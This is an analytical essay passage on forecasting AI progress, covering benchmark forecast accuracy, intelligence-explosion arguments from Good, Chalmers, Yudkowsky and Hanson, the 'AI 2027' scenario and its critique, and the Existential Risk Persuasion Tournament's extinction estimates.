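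In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. "AI 2027" also did well by his count, since events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Todd had argued for fast progress before scoring the forecasts, and he chose which ones to discuss, but the main numbers are public. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on the benchmark questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On the eight-hour horizon, though, they predicted faster progress than the experts did.

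Careful forecasters aimed too low because they treated the recent acceleration in AI progress as noise. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. Superforecasters learn to do the same, because an unusual stretch of data is often followed by an ordinary one. This habit works well in politics, but trends that revert turned out to be the wrong reference class for these forecasts.

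Todd also misread percentages. When a score is low, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20, yet he had treated it as similar to going from 10 to 12. Forecasters can correct for this by extrapolating the odds, which are the percentage correct divided by the percentage incorrect (a score of 40 percent gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67). Extrapolation was more accurate than cautious forecasting, but it depends on choosing the right starting point. Scores on FrontierMath were 2 percent in late 2024, 24 percent a few weeks later with o3, and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. If the odds kept growing at their 2025 rate, starting from 2 percent gives a forecast of 91 percent for September 2026, very near the actual score, while starting from 24 percent gives only 55 percent.

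### Firms, investors and the forecasters themselves

Such curves do not continue by themselves, as MacKenzie argued about Moore's law. Companies have to raise money, choose what to work on and decide which results to publish. Forecasters did consider these factors, but the clearest examples of their doing so produced poor forecasts.

The AI Digest's respondents were furthest off on Cybench. According to Epoch, many of them argued that a company would be reluctant to report a high score in cybersecurity because it would attract scrutiny, but companies reported the scores anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents made the opposite argument, that companies advertised this test and employed people to improve their results on it, and the median forecast was too high. Cotra had likewise used a sensible argument about how research communities behave, and it made her estimate of efficiency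 less accurate. She lowered the estimate partly because large groups of researchers can work directly on a well-defined test, while nobody can do so for transformative AI.

These were guesses about institutions that most of the forecasters had not studied. A sociologist who had spent a year inside an AI company might have known that staff wanted to publish the Cybench score. But neither Epoch's review nor Todd's identifies a forecaster who used such research and made better forecasts as a result.

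Rivalry is a better example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, distrusted Cotra's whole method and expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, many people would work hard to find better ones, and somebody would succeed before then. So far, existing methods have instead improved faster than Cotra assumed. His argument about how ambitious people respond to slow progress still pointed to earlier dates, as later evidence has, but he gave no figure that anyone could use in a model.

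Social knowledge might also help correct the forecasters. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's result in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for efficiency, another input would have changed to keep the date respectable. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision went in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she had attributed it largely to thinking and talking with people, not to events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of efficiency existed, so she had little room to adjust that figure. The commenter answered that her revision had changed about five things, any of which she could have changed in 2020.

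The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test, and no one in 2020 could have used it to decide whether to move the forecast dates earlier or later. Another commenter had believed until recently that forecasters set their dates too early because they hope to live to see AGI. A fair test would ask some forecasters to publish their dates under their own names and others to give theirs privately, then compare the two sets.

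Over the next few years, economic history could matter most for forecasting investment. A commenter asked Alexander what would happen if the funding ran out. He guessed that the surviving companies would buy the data centres cheaply and that progress would slow by a year or two. The reply was that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the supply of computation would stop growing exponentially. In the extreme case, where the supply did not grow at all and methods still became three times as efficient each year, a thousandfold gain in effective computation would take 6.3 years instead of 2.9. Curves of past AI performance do not include an AI crash, but historians who have studied how railway and telecommunications networks fared after their booms could help to choose between these views.

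### High scores and useful work

Benchmarks consist mainly of tasks that a computer can mark. Companies also train their models most effectively on such tasks, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Benchmark scores can therefore rise quickly while other abilities lag behind. A researcher who studied how AI companies choose their tests might have predicted this gap better than someone looking at the scores.

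Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The best test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, but METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her workplace, Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

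In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work, using figures OpenAI and Google had published on how their models handle work inside the companies. He compared 80 percent horizons, the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on both benchmarks and real work doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind. Naam thinks it is improving more slowly than that. His comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He inferred many of the METR figures from a different index, and employees sometimes assign tasks that cannot be done. If more than a fifth of tasks are impossible, even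 a perfect model has no 80 percent horizon.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and have a clear definition of success, and the people it timed knew no more about the project than a new employee would. In real jobs, people rely on months of conversations and tacit knowledge of how a piece of software behaves.

People can forecast AI abilities accurately and still misjudge AI companies' revenue and the public's concern about technology. The AI Digest's respondents came within one point on FrontierMath, but they expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Epoch suspects that the respondents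 had less good data to extrapolate from on revenue and public concern.

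## The intelligence explosion in argument, scenario and fiction

The most influential forecast about AI predates the benchmark scores that some later forecasts start from. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted an intelligence explosion by argument alone. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

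### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, so machine intelligence would grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.
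5. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not before the year 2000.

The first step is a definition, and the third follows from the first two. The second depends on an empirical assumption, that machine design requires mostly thinking, even though the step sounds like a truism. A chip designer also needs a factory, and an AI researcher also needs computers to run experiments.

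Good wrote that the explosion in the fourth step would "unquestionably" follow, but logic supports only the first round of improvement. If people built the machine and it designs machines better than they do, its best design should be better than itself. How much better, how soon, and whether the next machine could do the same are empirical questions. The fifth step is also empirical, and Good got the date wrong.

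The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument more carefully in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

| Step | Kind of claim | Chalmers's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There will be AI within centuries | Empirical | Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, so engineers should manage it too |
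| 2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades | Empirical | Engineers will probably build AI by a method they can extend |
| 3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades | Empirical | More intelligent designers produce correspondingly more intelligent designs |
| 4. There will be AI++ within centuries | Logical | It follows from the first three |

The evolutionary argument for the first step is weaker than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), summarises an objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so we would find ourselves on a planet where it did even if it evolved on almost no others. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the argument survives this objection, partly because octopuses and crows evolved some similar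 abilities separately.

The third step depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the original, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. If the first gain is 10 percent but each later gain is half the one before, no successor is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original.

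Economists have measured something similar for computer chips. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that is 15 percent more researchers per doubling. Suppose chips did the research, so that each doubling also doubled the research workforce. Each doubling would then take a little under 60 percent as long as the last (1.15 ÷ 2), and if the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Nobody expects that, because factories and experiments would slow progress first. The finding therefore suggests that machine researchers could keep pace with the growing difficulty of research, but it doesn't show that research labour is the only constraint.

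Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. By defeaters he meant disasters, people's unwillingness to build such machines, and deliberate prevention. Political scientists and sociologists study these things, so his forecast is conditional and leaves out what they study.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky, taking the inside view, argued that natural selection had designed human brains and brains had designed tools and institutions, but no brain had ever redesigned itself. He concluded that past growth rates would no longer be a guide once an AI could improve its own design. He compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in an atomic pile. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 new ones on average, the reaction doubles about every 1,155 rounds,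 but at 0.9994 it dies out. He thought one small project might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, and overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson took the outside view and asked how fast the world economy had grown in earlier eras.

| Era | Output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
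| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

If another change of era brought a similar speed-up, output would double every three weeks (15 years ÷ 250) to three months (15 years ÷ 60). Hanson's own estimates of the doubling time varied with the data he used, and some were only days. He thought the change might come within a century, probably through computer copies of human brains. He also expected the whole economy to speed up together, because inventors trade with one another and good ideas leak.

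The answer from these figures depends on the choice of reference class. Hanson chose changes of era, a class with two members here. Human-level AI could instead belong with electricity, the car and the computer, which changed daily life while output kept doubling about every 15 years.

| Reference class | Doubling time | Growth in output over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of era, with the smaller speed-up | 3 months | About a trillion-fold |
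| Major inventions of the industrial era | 15 years | 1.6-fold |

There is no statistical test for choosing between the two rows. An economic historian could judge how reliable the figures are (those for the distant past rest largely on guesses about population) and explain why farming and industry sped up growth when the wheel and the printing press did not. But anyone who used that explanation to classify AI would be reasoning from causes, as Yudkowsky did. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's concepts, such as recursive self-improvement, had never been tested on past data, while those of growth economics had. Yudkowsky replied in effect that a superficial similarity between AI and farming was no evidence that the same causes were at work.

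Events since 2008 have supported each of them on some points. Several large companies have spent enormous sums and stayed close together at the front, which looks more like Hanson's picture than a small project overtaking everyone. But the progress came from machine learning, not from copied brains, and neither man expected the leading programs to be ones trained on huge amounts of human writing.

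Their main disagreement, now usually called the question of takeoff speed, is still open, and people define "fast" and "slow" differently. As Sarma and colleagues explain, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if machines go from human-level to superintelligent in minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls one slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

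### An argument with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and he and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

AI 2027 starts from a trend model that extends METR's time horizons up to a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The scenario places the coder's arrival in early 2027.

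Next they estimated how much such a system would speed up research. They guessed that people working alone would need roughly four years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI better than any person at all AI research. They also guessed that AI would make research 5 times faster at the start of this stage and 25 times faster by the end. If the speed grows exponentially in between, the four years shrink to about five months. Good made the same argument but wrote "unquestionably" where they gave a number, which is still a judgement.

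They explored the politics through about 25 war games in which people played governments and AI companies. Helmer and Rescher had recommended such games in 1959. A game can reveal a move that nobody at a desk had thought of, but it cannot show how likely the move is, because the players are not the real officials and the organisers choose the starting position.

Finally they wrote the story one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, and many readers mistook 2027 for the writers' expected date. Someone who gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 12 to 2029 and 10 to 2030 has 2027 as the most likely year and a median in 2030.

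### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the timeline model. The forecasters had given about 40 percent of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total for all doublings is

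4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Starting from the model's 15 minutes, AI can do tasks that take a person ten working years after 37 months; starting from 15 nanoseconds, it can do them after 45. A starting horizon sixty billion times shorter therefore delays the result by only eight months. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, for which the forecasters had offered little evidence and no range of uncertainty.

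The physicist then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both curves matched the past data almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. When run backwards, the model also implied that AI research was going 66 percent faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. A graph that the group had shared widely did not come from the model.

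The forecasters accepted several of these points, paid the critic $500 and revised the model. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they asked which better model people should use. The critic declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work whichever curve proved right. That is sensible advice for a government building up its expertise, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year degree or research programme, because that choice depends on when superhuman coders arrive.

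Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later compared both curves with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The 80 percent time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The critic was right about the graph and the weak justification, but the forecast of the horizon itself was still good after its first months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", among them that nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers and that the shape of the curve is disputed. They turned to other measures, mainly how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

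The critique used algebra and a rerun of the code, much as Boyd's criticism of World2 had, and needed no sociology.

### Scores and revisions

Most scenarios are too vague to score, but this one contained numbers.

| "AI 2027" predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5 percent |
| Yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
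| A value of $500 billion for that company by June | October |
| Assistants that use a computer appear, but few people adopt them | Correct |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress on such measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in a note added in the summer. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, this would happen between about December 2027 and May 2029 (21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months). At 75 percent, it would happen between August 2027 and late 2028.

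The forecasters were grading themselves, and the result depends on how they averaged. When they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping predictions by category, the average was already 75 percent in February. More importantly, AI's speed-up of research, on which the whole explosion depends, was among the things running behind. They had overestimated how much AI tools were helping researchers at the start of 2025.

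The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues record that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his AGI estimate to around 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changes this large make it unreasonable to plan around a particular year, but they show forecasters responding to evidence rather than defending a published story.

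The biggest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). By this measure, events were five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been below 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

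In the update, all the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simple extrapolations give arrival dates for the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median arrival date of February 2027.

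They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The input is the largest source of uncertainty. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's whole range gives an AI speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the low end would be much less surprising. But several of their methods use different data and still point to 2027 or 2028.

### AI systems that do AI research

Other evidence shows which parts of research AI speeds up, although much of it dates from before 2026. In 2024 interviews that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers described partial automation of time-consuming engineering work. In RE-Bench, a 2024 test, AI agents could beat human experts at short research engineering tasks, but the humans' scores improved more with extra time. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was above the experts' level.

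The RAND report also describes a July 2025 workshop where experts broadly agreed that leading companies were already using their own AI systems to speed up research, but disagreed sharply about how far this could go. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI tools reportedly made programming and machine-learning research much more productive, while people still directed research strategy and came up with new hypotheses.

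This division of labour is consistent with METR's estimate, because much of AI research is ordinary engineering. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for programming and four for waiting while experiments run. If agents make the programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research goes about twice as fast without the agents inventing anything. Even if programming took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. For research to go 25 times as fast, AI would have to choose better experiments or find ways to manage with fewer, and people still did most of that work in early 2026.

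A company may also automate more of its research just to keep up its old pace. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating more research work need not produce more results, and that most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in emphasising AI's contribution. Researchers' impressions can mislead too. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

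An ethnographer inside an AI company could study what researchers do with the time that agents save them, and where work now piles up. The findings would improve the ten-week example above, which uses made-up values of six and four. Economists could estimate how far computing power can replace staff. Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting relies on a narrow range of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They give no example of a forecast that these specialists have improved.

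### Stories as a source of ideas

The same report also recommends fiction. Trend extrapolation cannot predict a break in the trend, and Sarma and colleagues write that science fiction has shown "predictive value for discontinuous change". Their examples are cyberspace, social media that everyone uses, and the attention economy, all of which novelists described before they existed. (AI models wrote most of the report's first draft, under the direction of its human authors.)

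Three successes do not establish a success rate, because writers have published many thousands of stories and most of the inventions in them never appeared. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, compared stories more systematically by listing features of how AI actually developed, scoring famous stories from 0 to 5 on each, and combining the scores into a ranking. These are the top five stories, with two of the features.

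| Story | Overall score | Ability grows with scale | AI makes discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 | 1 | 0 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 | 2 | 0 |

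One person scored the stories with hindsight, and another reader might rank them differently. Still, the pattern is useful. Chiang's characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures. The creatures' maker then goes out of business, leaving them on an ageing platform that is expensive to replace. In Heinlein's novel, a computer learns humour from two people's ratings of jokes, much as companies now train models on human ratings. The computer can help run a revolution but cannot reliably tell whether a joke is funny. A forecaster who had read these books in 2015 might have expected AI with very uneven abilities, trained on people's reactions and sold by companies that could fail.

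The same forecaster would have learned almost nothing about the intelligence explosion. All five stories score zero for discoveries and at most 2 for scale, the two features that matter most for forecasting it. Yu also found no story from before 2017 that described the main technical idea behind today's models or the quick progress from chatbots to agents that find new mathematics. Capability forecasters who extrapolated computing power were better guides to these developments. Yu agrees with the novelist Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts.

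Grba is harsher. He accepts that stories about AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but he does not think they offer valid foresight, because writers shape them as drama for a popular audience. He also warns that engineers may treat an idea as established because it appears in a favourite story, whether or not it is sound. The idea of an intelligence explosion has moved back and forth between science and fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, was both a computer scientist and a novelist. If many engineers grew up on the same novels, their agreement about the future is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

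Forecasters can reasonably use fiction to collect possibilities, then estimate their probabilities by other means. Nobody has yet tested whether forecasters who read novels first make better forecasts.

### How detail misleads

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with discrimination. Most people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability of A and B together can never be higher than the probability of A.

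Forecasters make the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47 against 0.14 percent), although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the combined story seem more likely.

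In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus uses the Linda problem to criticize the scenario. He argues that narrative technique, not forecasting, makes it convincing, and that it moves to scenes in the White House when it should explain how engineers built the next system. To show how improbable the whole scenario is, he imagines eight necessary steps, each with a 5 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

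The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are arbitrary and the steps are not independent. An AI that can do all of a company's programming is much more likely to become good at research than one that cannot. If each of eight steps has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 17 percent. Superintelligence could also arrive in another year, from another company, or without the scenario's politics, so its probability is the sum over all the stories that end in it. Tversky and Kahneman's result is a reason to give "AI 2027" as written a tiny probability and to suspect one's own reaction after reading it, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

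In spring 2025, Marcus also saw a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research arriving by the end of that year, and he said any delay would push back every later step in the scenario. The scenario has fallen behind schedule, but by months so far, while he had expected a delay of years, if not decades.

Detail also has advantages. Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of scenarios say critics have to name the step they find implausible when the steps are specific. "AI 2027" did provoke an unusually precise argument, about a 10 percent parameter, and nobody could have graded a vaguer document. One remedy for the drawbacks of detail is to publish the probability of the broad outcome first, then several different stories that lead to it and some that do not. The two endings of "AI 2027" do a little of this, but they start from nearly the same premises.

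### Predictions as orders

Marcus worries that the scenario will help bring about what it warns against. Companies that need to raise money benefit when outsiders say that AGI is imminent, and officials who read about a race with China may decide to race.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more broadly, in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), that powerful people's predictions work as commands. She writes that most predictions contain "veiled orders". When an executive says that his product will be the most important in history, he is selling it, and people who believe him will act in ways that make it true. She calls uncritical belief "obeying in advance", a phrase she takes from the historian Timothy Snyder. She points out that smart glasses that record their surroundings have failed in the market before, and that buyers could make them fail again. She advises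 asking who is predicting, who gains if people believe the prediction, and what data support it, and then asking what future we want instead of accepting the questions that technology companies choose.

This is a strong argument about authority. An accurate prediction can still deserve suspicion, because an executive who persuades investors can buy the chips that make his forecast come true. The argument is less useful for judging accuracy. Véliz calls our record of predicting disruptive technology "abysmal", but the record for solar costs and for some AI benchmarks is good. In Todd's ranking, company leaders came closer than the superforecasters and the public, who had a much smaller commercial stake. Over the past two years, a person who discounted every forecast made by someone with a stake in it would have been more wrong about AI than one who believed the executives and added a few months.

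The answers to her questions also differ between forecasters. Lifland and colleagues forecast that the AI researcher will arrive in 2027, then openly demand that companies pause or slow down together and that governments then reach an international agreement. If governments agree, it will not arrive that year, and the forecast will be as hard to score as Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons.

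## The probability of human extinction

Many people who want AI companies to slow down think that AI could kill everyone, and some of them estimate the probability. The largest organised attempt to estimate such probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes up to 2100. The organisers hoped that specialists and superforecasters would persuade each other, but neither group changed its forecasts much.

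### Four months of argument

The organisers knew that the subject was poorly suited to a forecasting tournament. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that nearer events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find.

According to the organisers' full report, 80 of the participants were experts and the other 89 were superforecasters, though some summaries reverse the two numbers. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The tournament had four stages.

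1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. The merged teams read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Because nobody could collect a prize after extinction, for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the others' forecasts and those who came closest scored best. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive written arguments.

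The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are specialists in that row's subject. The AI figures come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the organisers, the nuclear figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
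|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters gave much lower chances of extinction from engineered diseases (0.01 percent), natural diseases (0.0018 percent) and events such as asteroid impacts (0.0043 percent). Their estimates for all the separate causes add up to 0.47 percent, less than half of their estimate of the total risk. Medians of separate questions need not add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have allowed for unlisted causes.

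The groups mostly agreed where they had past data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the groups gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. They disagreed most about things that had never happened. For nuclear weapons, much of the argument was about how severe a nuclear winter would be, which is a question for climate scientists and agronomists.

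The superforecasters and experts disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would follow. After the tournament, the organisers asked for new estimates that assumed AGI by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent in the tournament to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

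Participants may have failed to converge because the debate was poor. They later wrote that they had little energy left by the time the teams merged, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype.

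Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest as a psychological explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

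The organisers later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to discuss it for roughly 50 to 100 hours each. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups came to understand each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates. They also searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and could change their minds, but they expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was about timing, since the worried group saw a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance.

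### The forecasts with known results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's forecasting questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
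|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This agrees with Todd's later finding that superforecasters were among the most cautious about AI. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their errors were smaller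 on AI but larger on climate technology.

Individual participants did much better than members of the public but failed to beat the simple assumptions that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the median beat the assumption of a continuing trend.

These results don't establish whose estimate of extinction to believe, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. Forecasting a test score well requires knowing how fast AI is improving, but a forecast of extinction also depends on what more capable systems would do and how well people could defend themselves.

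Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement either. Suppose someone thinks the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the probability that the superforecasters' estimate is right rises only from 50 to 50.7 percent (0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97)).

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why a long record of other forecasts would not help much in judging a forecaster's probability of extinction. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never answers below 1 percent would give 1 percent to a one-in-a-million disaster, ten thousand times the true probability. It would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that this forecaster is worse than one who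 always gives the true probability, if the two forecast separate sets of events.

The example requires more questions than necessary, because luck affects both forecasters alike when they answer the same questions. By a similar calculation, about 80,000 shared questions would give the better forecaster a 95 percent chance of scoring higher. That is still about two thousand times as many as the 38 that now have answers.

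Reciprocal scoring is another way to identify good forecasters, and those who scored best gave lower risks. The median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did well partly by predicting one another, which may be easy in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

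### Other ways to estimate the risk

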